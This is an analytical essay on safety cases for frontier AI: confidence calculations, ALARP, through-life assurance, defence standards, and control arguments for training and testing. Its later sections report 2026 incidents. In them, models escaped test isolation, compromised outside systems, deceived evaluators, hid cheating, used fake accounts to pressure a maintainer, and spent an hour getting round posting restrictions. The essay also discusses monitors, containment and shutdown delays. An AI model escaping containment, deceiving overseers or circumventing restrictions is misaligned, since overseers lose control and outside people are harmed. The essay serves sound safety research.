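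Some researchers doubt that such calculations belong in release decisions. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. They had no suitable worked example for testing the other three. When they cut the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, one method's calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Other methods could hide one badly supported claim among many good ones.

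The only evidence Graydon and Holloway found in favour of the methods was one experiment on 31 master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone recommended them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check the logic of an argument before calculating anything. Such a check would immediately rule out a claim with 0.01% confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby's new method would give a figure close to zero anyway. This answers the particular examples well, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are right in practice. Showing that would require comparing many such estimates with what later happened, and catastrophes from frontier AI are hopefully too rare for anyone to do so.

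Words have their own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, although they also mention the overconfident risk figures behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that nobody can assess risk properly without putting a number on confidence. A simple formula in Bloomfield and Rushby's report supports them. If *c* is the confidence that a safety argument is sound, the overall risk is

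*R* = *cR*<sub>sound</sub> + (1 − *c*)*R*<sub>unsound</sub>

Suppose an argument concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million per year, and a reviewer is 95% confident in it. If the argument is wrong, she thinks the chance could be one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000 per year, 500 times the figure in the argument. To get it down to one in ten million, she would need to be more than 99.99% confident. She can find a gap this large with rough numbers, even if they are too rough to certify that a model is safe.

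### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires a firm to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the firm may then stop. The Court of Appeal explained the idea in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal mine owner. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

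HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm can stop adding safety measures when the next one would cost more than it is worth, but under ALARP it must continue until the cost would be far greater than the benefit.

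No fixed formula defines "far greater". HSE's rules of thumb for nuclear safety include allowing costs of up to twice the benefits for low risks to the public and up to ten times the benefits for high risks. SHP, a trade magazine, reports that Lord Mance questioned the test in a later case.

A developer could apply the same reasoning to testing, which reduces risk when it leads to a fix or a decision not to release. Suppose another month of red teaming would cost $3 million and have a 2% chance of finding a fixable flaw that would otherwise cause $100 million of harm. The expected benefit is $2 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour stopping. But if stopping is justified only when the cost is more than ten times the expected benefit, the developer should continue unless the month would cost more than $20 million.

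This is more practical than demanding proof of a tiny failure rate, and it allows a firm to stop while some risk remains. The stop is provisional, because HSE expects firms to review new control methods from time to time and to add stronger controls if a danger turns out to be greater than they thought. It will also accept weaker controls if the danger turns out to be smaller.

ALARP works best where people know roughly how often accidents happen and how bad they are. HSE warns that firms often have limited information about both, and advises them to check how much their conclusions change when they vary the inputs. For a catastrophe, the conclusions could change completely. A safeguard against an event that would kill a million people saves one life a year on average if it lowers the yearly chance of that event by one in a million, but 1,000 lives if it lowers the chance by one in 1,000.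 The developer could not establish which figure is right through any feasible amount of testing, and this thousandfold uncertainty is far larger than a gross disproportion factor of two or ten.

A large enough harm also makes almost any precaution look proportionate, so a developer following the rule may never have grounds to stop. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a confidence figure could show when to end safety work on a less critical system, but that for the most critical systems it may be clear that "maximum assurance effort will always be necessary". They also describe a circular problem. A developer may rely on monitoring because it cannot foresee novel attacks, but it would have to estimate the harm from those same attacks before accepting its remaining doubt about the monitoring.

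In most workplaces, inspectors avoid such calculations by comparing a firm's precautions with recognised good practice. Frontier AI has little settled practice to compare with. Barrett and colleagues note that it has no equivalent of the standards for car electronics and aircraft software, which specify how rigorous the safety work must be for each level of risk. One company's stricter safeguards would not establish good practice, since HSE does not treat a high standard as reasonably practicable for everyone just because a few firms have adopted it.

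HSE also accepts that accidents will sometimes happen even when a risk is ALARP. Society can live with this when an accident is limited and people can learn from it, as Britain did after Piper Alpha, but it is much harder to accept when an accident could kill millions. The Ministry of Defence requires a risk to be tolerable as well as ALARP, and for frontier AI tolerability may matter more. A developer could take every reasonably practicable precaution and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. More testing would not change that, and the developer would have to withhold the model.

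## The objection from through-life assurance

By the time a developer decides whether to withhold a finished model, it has already made most of the choices that shaped the model's dangers. Safety engineers would have begun asking about safety earlier. They define "assurance" as the work of reaching well-founded confidence that a system is safe, and they expect it to continue from the first design until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues argue that people who write safety cases for frontier AI use the method's name but omit much of this work.

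### What safety engineers do over a system's life

Engineers start by defining the system and the setting in which people will use it, and then look for hazards. Feakins and colleagues take their terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. In a nuclear plant, for example, a toxic chemical is a hazard and a spill is a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

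The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), an edition of Defence Standard 00-56, sets the order in which military contractors should deal with a hazard. They should eliminate it if they can, and otherwise reduce the risk, first with engineered measures and then with measures that depend on people. For example, a plant that uses a toxic chemical could switch to a harmless one, or failing that put the toxic one in sealed pipes, and only then rely on training its staff to handle it carefully. Once the toxic chemical is gone, a stuck valve or a tired operator's mistake cannot release it.

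An AI developer could try to eliminate a hazard by keeping information about weapons out of the training data. Classifiers are an engineered measure, and staff review of suspicious accounts is a human one. An engineer who ranked elimination first, engineered measures second and human measures third would prefer a model that is incapable of a harm to one whose safeguards prevent it, and so would not treat the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation arguments as interchangeable.

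Contractors keep a hazard log, a continually updated record of the hazards, how each could lead to an accident, and what they are doing about it. Some risk nearly always remains, and a risk owner (or "duty holder") decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under the 2007 standard, the duty holder works for the Ministry and must agree with the contractor that the evidence is sufficient before accepting a risk. If they cannot agree, an independent party arbitrates.

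After that, the contractor still has to collect data from the system's use, study accidents and near misses, and investigate anything that might refute the safety case. If the data do refute it, the contractor must make the system safe and update the case.

Feakins and colleagues sketch how an AI developer might handle information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The training data are too vast to clean completely, so the developer cannot eliminate the hazard. It trains the model with human feedback, an imperfect safeguard, and then adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Finally, the risk owner may accept that the human feedback has made the model more sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users).

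That last step is odd, because sycophancy is a side effect of one of the safeguards, and the more serious residual risk is that someone still gets help with a weapon. Feakins and colleagues do not discuss who should accept that risk or on what grounds.

In some industries engineers also set a target for how much their safeguards must achieve, known as a Safety Integrity Level. They work out the target from a risk assessment. In its simplest form, the calculation is

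required reduction = risk without safeguards / tolerable risk

Suppose an unprotected model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and the tolerable chance is 1 in 100,000. The safeguards then have to cut the risk by a factor of 100. The developer has to study the unprotected model to set this target, and test the safeguards to find out whether they meet it. Even a single argument about a model with dangerous abilities therefore requires both kinds of evidence.

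Feakins and colleagues see a rough parallel between integrity levels and both Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google's critical capability levels. But each company defines its own levels, whereas integrity levels usually come from industry standards. Safety engineers have also long had doubts about integrity levels.

### Borrowed authority

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and researchers who recommend them for AI often begin by mentioning such industries. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning like this:

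1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries have techniques that would also be useful for frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that if nobody carries the relevant techniques over, the second premise is irrelevant and the conclusion loses its support. They think this is close to what has happened, because AI safety cases "rarely or insufficiently" treat safety as something to work on throughout a system's life.

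The reasoning is valid, but its condition, that *no* relevant techniques carry over, is not met. AI researchers have adopted several, including explicit claims, a stated scope and the standard notations. Feakins and colleagues themselves praise the rigour of the testing methods. Safety cases are also worth writing for a reason that doesn't depend on other industries. UK AISI points out that showing a system to be safe requires a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them.

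The criticism still holds in a narrower form, since a developer cannot cite the nuclear industry's experience as a reason to trust a method that nuclear engineers would consider incomplete.

Feakins and colleagues also list some departures from normal practice. For example, the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues links evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument to explain why the evidence is enough. This is a fair complaint, but Goemans and colleagues could address it without changing their approach.

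A more awkward departure from engineering practice is that some of the most detailed AI safety cases deal with misuse. Engineers have traditionally kept safety cases, which deal with accidents, separate from security cases, which deal with attacks. The Ministry's 2007 standard defines an accident as an "unintended event", but somebody who uses a model to build a weapon intends the result. Safety engineering may therefore have less to offer on misuse than on other dangers. This is also a difficulty for Feakins and colleagues, since one of the two dangers in their example is that a model gives out information about weapons.

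### The comparison with aircraft

Feakins and colleagues also object to the kind of evidence that AI developers offer. In their view, developers argue that a model is safe to release because they looked for problems at release and found none. An aircraft, they argue, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do test, for example, what a bird strike does to a propeller, but each test is one step in a much longer argument.

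The earlier formula for a failed capability test supports this point. When the tests had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, a reviewer who initially put the probability of that ability at 50% still put it at 23% after the model failed them. If the way the developer built the model had already lowered the starting probability to 10%, the same failed tests would leave only about 3%. Evidence about design makes up for some of the weakness of tests, and it still holds if the model recognises that it is being tested.

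But the reviewer needs a reason to start at 10%. Engineers understand materials and forces well enough to calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it, but AI developers cannot calculate from a training plan exactly what a model will be able to do. If they filter the training data, they find out how well this worked mainly by testing the finished model, which brings back the problems with tests. Even for aircraft, Littlewood and Strigini found that good development methods could not raise confidence in software nearly as far as the targets required. Feakins and colleagues are right that AI safety cases lack this kind of evidence, but an AI developer would find it much harder to supply than an aircraft maker would.

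Some early choices do affect safety in foreseeable ways. Feakins and colleagues mention new model designs that might perform better but whose reasoning would be harder to read. A developer that adopted such a design could lose much of the evidence it now gets from reading a model's reasoning, and no test at release would restore that evidence. If the developer started its safety case only when the model was finished, nobody would have had to justify choosing that design.

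### An example that covers the whole life of a model

Feakins and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a small safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a given setting, such as public release through an API or use in critical transport infrastructure. Below it are two hazardous events: the output of dangerous CBRN information, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Researchers disagree about what deceptive alignment means, so the developer has to choose between two published definitions.

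For each event, the developer has to show that it put sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and after deployment. Feakins and colleagues suggest evidence for each goal. For CBRN information, it runs roughly as follows:

- During development, the developer filters the training data and shows that the model gives fewer harmful answers than earlier ones. Further training limits how much of the remaining knowledge the model will reveal.
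- At deployment, written rules for the model make jailbreaks harder, and the developer reports how many hours red-teamers needed to find one. It checks users' identities and lets only identified organisations or researchers fine-tune the model.
- After deployment, the developer monitors the model's outputs and measures how reliably it detects harmful ones.

To address deceptive alignment, the developer could reward sound reasoning steps during training and show that the model's written reasoning had become more faithful, meaning that it more accurately described how the model reached its answers. The developer would also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it could distinguish tests from real use, and use another model to monitor it for deception. After release, monitors would check for unfaithful reasoning in the model's responses to a sample of users' requests, and people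 would review a set of cases by hand to measure the monitors' accuracy.

Laying the argument out by stage makes its dependencies easy to see. For example, if the developer published the model's weights, it could no longer rely on identity checks or monitoring, and the argument would rest almost entirely on the controls from development.

The example is much weaker as an argument that a model is safe. All the results are blanks, written as "X%", and Feakins and colleagues do not suggest what values would make the controls "sufficient". Several of the blanks are for improvements, and a model that gives half as many harmful answers as its predecessor may still give far too many. Most of the evidence is test results, so the example contains little of the reasoning from design that the aircraft comparison calls for.

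The developer is supposed to fill in one of the blanks with an upper limit on the percentage of examples that showed the model was aware of being evaluated. Astra often recognised tests, so a reassuring number would be hard to give.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss a result from OpenAI and Apollo, who reported that deliberative alignment could reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But by their own definition, a rate of misbehaviour is not a risk, because it leaves out the severity of the harm. Scheming in 1% of cases might be tolerable in a model that drafts advertisements, but hardly in one that guards a power grid.

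Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think the ALARP rule eases this problem, but it helps only if someone first puts a finite value on extinction, because no cost could be grossly disproportionate to reducing the chance of an infinite harm.

The hazard log is a more practical part of the proposal. *Safety Cases*, the general guide by Clymer and colleagues, covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, by which a badly specified goal is a hazard even before it could cause harm on that scale. A developer could log the problem in a weak model and track it through later models, and would then have a record of it by the time it became dangerous.

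### What the defence standards require

Feakins and colleagues accuse Bowen and colleagues of attacking a straw man. They say Bowen and colleagues interpret the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards to mean that tests only need to confirm one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. They call this interpretation questionable and point to the Ministry's extensive guidance on managing equipment throughout its life.

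The charge is partly unfair. Bowen and colleagues cite a 1997 document only for a definition of a safety case, and they do not attribute the stopping claim to the Ministry. They say the claim follows "under this view", meaning the view that safety tests exist to support safety cases, and they list it among opposing views in order to reject it.

Feakins and colleagues have a point about the substance. Bowen and colleagues reply only that tests have other uses, which leaves the impression that a safety case needs just one of the two arguments. That impression fits badly even with the definition they quote, which calls for a "comprehensive" case.

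The document they cite is the guidance volume of Defence Standard 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). It deals specifically with software and has sections on the software safety case, safety analysis, a records log, reviews and audits. It was also long out of date. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014), the Ministry declared it obsolete on 29 April 2005 and expected Defence Standard 00-56 to provide the guidance instead. Relying on 00-56 for guidance proved difficult, and the old standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded.

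The 2007 edition of 00-56 covers whole systems, including the people who operate them, and its requirements conflict with the stopping claim in several places:

| Stopping claim | Defence Standard 00-56 (2007) |
|---|---|
| A developer with strong safeguards does not need to know what the model could do without them. | The amount of safety work must match the risk the system would pose with no mitigation. The more a safeguard is supposed to reduce the risk, the more evidence the contractor needs for it. |
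| One compelling argument is enough. | The evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one piece does not undermine the whole argument. |
| Testing can stop once the developer has confirmed the argument. | The contractor must maintain the safety case for the life of the contract, and the case must address the full life of the system, from concept to disposal. |

A contractor could satisfy the second requirement with a single argument if several kinds of evidence supported it. The standard also allows a decision to end once the contractor and the duty holder agree that the evidence is sufficient. They then accept the risk, and the system can go into service. The stopping claim is therefore nearly true of a single decision, but it is wrong about the life of the system.

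The 2007 edition suggests how the misunderstanding could arise, though it cannot prove what the Ministry intended ten years earlier. The definition of a safety case mentions an argument, evidence, an application and an environment, but not time. Someone who read only the definition could reasonably conclude that a safety case is a document that a developer finishes, because the duty to keep revising it is in other clauses. The Ministry has since revised the standard, whose eighth issue is *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), and ASEMS guidance on safety cases still includes periodic review.

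The standard also distinguishes the safety case from a safety case report, which summarises the case "at a particular instant in time". Much of what AI researchers call a safety case is written to support a single release decision, so it is closer to such a report.

Both papers reject the idea that testing can stop after one successful argument. Bowen and colleagues accept that this idea follows from relying on safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues disagree, because a proper safety case would already contain both kinds of evidence. The difference matters to anyone drafting a law. A safety engineer would probably have read the "reasonable safety case" in California's SB 1047 as a demand for through-life evidence, but a company in a hurry might not have. Legislators who want both kinds of evidence would do better to require both explicitly.

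### How narrow AI safety cases really are

Clymer and colleagues can reply that they deliberately and explicitly focused their guide on decisions about deployment, and that leaving out other decisions does not by itself make it mistaken. They apply a safety case to a "deployment window", a set period during which a model is in use. They also say that developers could adapt the method to decisions about whether to continue training.

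Feakins and colleagues answer that this separates stages that belong together. They argue that companies in other safety-critical industries could not declare a finished product safe by testing it while ignoring the decisions that produced it. This is a good objection to a developer that uses the guide as a complete method, but a weaker one to the guide itself.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system and draw on good practice in safety engineering. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, describes steps that developers can take during development and before release. Feakins and colleagues think the paper leaves these steps largely unexplored, and they make two specific complaints.

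Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture are relevant only for systems with low capability. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. Their argument is stronger, because a developer with a weak model can tolerate some carelessness, whereas one that relies on monitoring, account bans and rapid repairs depends every day on its staff doing these things well.

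Feakins and colleagues also object that Hilton and colleagues divide the work into separate safety cases, including one for pre-training, when a model learns from its huge collection of text. They fear that this would hide the connections between stages. But under the Ministry's 2007 standard, contractors are expected to use existing related safety cases and manage the interfaces between them. A separate case for pre-training would be compatible with through-life assurance as long as the later cases carried forward and checked its assumptions.

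AI safety cases also cover more of what happens after release than before it. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to deal with new kinds of attack, and the hypothetical developer in the misuse example keeps updating its estimate of the risk. Researchers have also begun to adapt "dynamic" safety cases, which change as live data comes in. The larger gap is at the start of development, when developers choose the data, training methods and model design.

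Westover (2026), writing from outside safety engineering, also argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that decisions about deployment come too late. He criticises proposals that would require a company to halt development if auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Thieves could steal research ideas from a company with poor security even if the company never released a dangerous model. He compares waiting for a dangerous deployment to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that might be weaker than the driver thinks.

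Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe, so he does not conclude that developers should write fuller safety cases. He worries that companies under strong pressure to continue would use fuller cases as a stamp of approval for whatever they were doing. This worry applies to through-life safety cases too. Safety engineers know it well, and the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006 warned against "paper safety".

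### Engineering methods and unsolved science

The objection by Feakins and colleagues assumes that AI developers could follow established methods if they chose to. Long (2026), a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, where Feakins and both colleagues work, doubts this. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, he accepts that assurance should run from development to retirement. But he argues that anyone who tries to apply it to a highly capable AI system immediately meets hard scientific problems, the same ones that researchers study in "agent foundations", the basic theory of systems that pursue goals.

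Long describes the first step as drawing a boundary around the system. The parts the designer controls usually go inside, and the environment goes outside. Designers overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too small, and have to deal with risks they cannot control if it is too large. Engineers then specify the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it should be safe, and usually consider only its intended use.

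For a self-driving car, the domain might be motorways in daylight. A general-purpose model's domain is much harder to specify because hundreds of millions of people use the model as they like. The boundary between the system and its environment is no easier to specify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, they acted on computers that an engineer would have counted as part of the environment. A boundary around everything such an agent might reach could include much of the internet, most of which no developer controls.

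Feakins and colleagues concede some of this. They expect that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to frontier AI, as will mathematical proofs of correctness, which are already hard to use for ordinary software. They still believe other techniques will carry over.

Developers could clearly adopt several parts of through-life assurance without any new science. A developer can keep a hazard log, name the person who accepts each residual risk, record why it chose one training method over another, and check the safety case against what happens after release. These steps would not show whether a model was hiding an ability or would behave well in untested situations. Long's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that through-life assurance could show a highly capable model to be safe, but it does not justify leaving out the parts that developers already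 know how to do.

### The BIG argument

Habli and six other researchers had already proposed a broader alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument combines the technical and social sides of safety, and a grounded one builds on established practice, such as matching the effort to the risk. Habli and his co-authors regard a safety case as both a document and a shared way of thinking about managing safety.

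Such an argument covers the whole system in its setting, and the model is only one part of it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The danger to patients depends on how often the model leaves something out, whether doctors have time to check the summaries, what they do when the service fails, and who can change the software. Tests of the model before and after mitigation would provide evidence for some branches of the argument, and the hospital would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

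Through-life assurance works best where someone knows the setting and has authority over it. The developer of a model with hundreds of millions of users cannot write a separate argument for every hospital, school and bank. The developer could instead state what it has shown about the model and under what conditions, and a hospital could show that its own use meets those conditions. The developer would then have to tell the hospital whenever it changed the model.

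A broader argument also contains more claims, and it can fail if any essential claim fails. It still depends on the hardest claims about the model itself. A hospital can ensure that doctors check every summary, but this will not stop someone elsewhere from using the same model to plan an attack. The developer would still have to show that the model could not help with the attack, or that its safeguards would work.

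## Safety arguments for training, testing and internal use

Most safeguards in a post-mitigation argument protect a released product. A model in training has no customers, so its developer has no accounts to ban or identities to check. The model may also be running code on the company's computers before the developer has finished training it to refuse harmful requests or stay within limits.

OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research tightly, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. First, researchers work with models that have not had the safety training and reviews required for release. Second, they sometimes run a model on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Third, a model takes an enormous number of actions during training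 that nobody checks one by one.

### Two tests that reached outside systems

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in early July 2026, models with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, without any human telling them to, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. Also without human instruction, they contacted one another across environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, as China's state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026).

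The model mainly responsible was a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not plan to release it, so a safety case written for a release decision would not have covered it.

OpenAI's rules had a similar gap. Its 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models at the High threshold, but required them during development only for models at the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so if the research model was about as capable, the framework did not require safeguards during its development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

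The other incident happened at AISI, also in July, during a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. AISI ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

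AISI later replayed the scenario. The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers about harm were a poor guide to its actions. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

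Other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic reviewed records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got out of a test environment, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. All three happened during tests by outside partners with misconfigured network isolation. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

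### Why a capability test needs its own safety argument

To find out what a model can do without safeguards, evaluators remove them, give the model tools and try to get its best performance. Each step makes the measurement more accurate but also makes the test more dangerous. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues warned about one of these dangers, the theft of helpful-only models. Since July 2026, developers have also had to plan for the model breaking out.

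To defend such a test, a developer has to assume that the model is capable of harm and argue that the restrictions around it will hold, which is a control argument. It cannot argue that the model is incapable of harm, because it is running the test to find out whether that is true. Even a developer whose case for release rests entirely on inability therefore needs a control argument to cover the testing period. For a possibly dangerous model, the evidence for the pre-mitigation argument thus depends on a version of the post-mitigation argument, although the stopping claim treats the two as alternatives.

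A small argument for a cybersecurity test might look like this:

- Top claim: the test poses no unacceptable risk to anyone outside it.
  - First sub-claim: the model cannot reach any system outside the test.
    - Evidence: an independent check of the network settings, and attempts by other strong models to get out.
  - Second sub-claim: if the model does get out, the developer will notice and stop it before it does serious harm.
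    - Evidence: timed drills of the whole process, from alert to shutdown.
  - Third sub-claim: nobody can copy or misuse the unprotected model.
    - Evidence: access records and security audits.
  - Fourth sub-claim: every outside organisation that runs the test meets the same conditions.
    - Evidence: an inspection before the developer hands over access.

Anthropic's three incidents would have defeated the first and fourth sub-claims. When OpenAI tightened its own controls in August, it promised to recommend controls to its outside testing partners. Making those controls a condition of access would be stronger than recommending them, and inspecting the partners' controls would give stronger evidence than either.

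The number of tests makes this harder. If each of Anthropic's incidents came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance of getting through 141,000 runs without an incident. The rate *p* then has to satisfy

(1 − *p*)<sup>141,000</sup> ≥ 0.95

which means no more than about one incident in 2.7 million runs, nearly 60 times lower. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they are not, because one wrong setting can expose every run in the same environment. Checking the settings is therefore worth far more than counting clean runs.

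Cutting off the internet removes most of the danger from a test but makes it less realistic. A real attacker's model would have internet access, and a model in an obviously artificial network may be more likely to recognise that it is being tested. But if the developer skips the test, it would release or keep using a model whose abilities it does not know. A sensible compromise is to start with small, fully isolated tests and relax the isolation only as the containment is shown to work. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it held back its largest training run and continued with smaller ones to check its safeguards.

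### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work on unreleased models several times in 2026:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Staff use of an unreleased model built for long tasks | With limited access and new monitoring, some weeks before 20 July |
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models' work in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access | One workload at a time, after a limited way of running code had returned fairly quickly |
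| From 7 August | Any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | As each workload moved to a secure environment; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run | The largest run was still on hold at the time of the announcement |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most advanced models | With training cut off from the internet |

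Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. It can also teach a model to keep trying when something blocks it. This persistence is useful in a coding assistant but dangerous when the obstacle is a security control.

The earliest pause came from internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had instructions to post its results only on the company's Slack. A public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and posted them there. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them. OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed this behaviour. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions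 rather than single actions. In replays of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, monitored use has to find the rest. This is reasonable, but it exposes the company's own staff and systems to behaviours that the tests missed. The public GitHub post shows that a mistake in internal use can also reach people outside the company.

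The August slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing down a model specifically because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the summer's security upgrades were insufficient.

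OpenAI rated this incident as less serious than July's. ChatGPT and other released products kept running because the pause applied only to internal development. The company decided not to restart the affected training run, even though the run had already penalised this kind of escape, as 北京商报 reports. Penalising escapes in training is evidently not enough to show that a model has learned not to escape. Work on the most advanced models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

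How long an escaped model stays free is the sum of three delays:

time at large = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

On 20 September, monitoring of an OpenAI training run raised an alert within 15 minutes, and people began to review it 3 minutes later. Detection worked well, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this was such an alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

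### The September guidelines for training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out how the company wanted to justify such runs in future. It called for structured safety documentation, and ideally full safety cases, before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

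The fullest account of the details comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The safety documentation has three technical parts:

- **Alignment training.** The developer reviews the training data, both automatically and by hand, and adjusts the graders that reward the model. AI agents look for faulty training tasks that a model could exploit to score well without doing the work. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them.
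- **Containment.** The developer protects both the isolated environment, or sandbox, and the infrastructure underneath it, and red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses. It stores the records of all agents in training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. Priority alerts have a time limit, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

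These parts correspond to claims that the model is unlikely to try to escape, that it could not get out if it tried, and that the developer would notice. The structure is sound because one part can fail while the others still hold. But all three depend on the developer anticipating the problem. Monitors that look for known types of misbehaviour may miss a new type, and red-teamers can overlook the same gap as the engineers.

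The automatic pause would also not have ended September's escape any sooner, because it deals with alerts that nobody acknowledges, and on 20 September people were looking at the alert within minutes. A stricter rule would pause the run first and let people restart it once they found the alert was false. This would interrupt more harmless runs, so a company would presumably hesitate to adopt it.

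Once the documentation is complete, someone who did not write it looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

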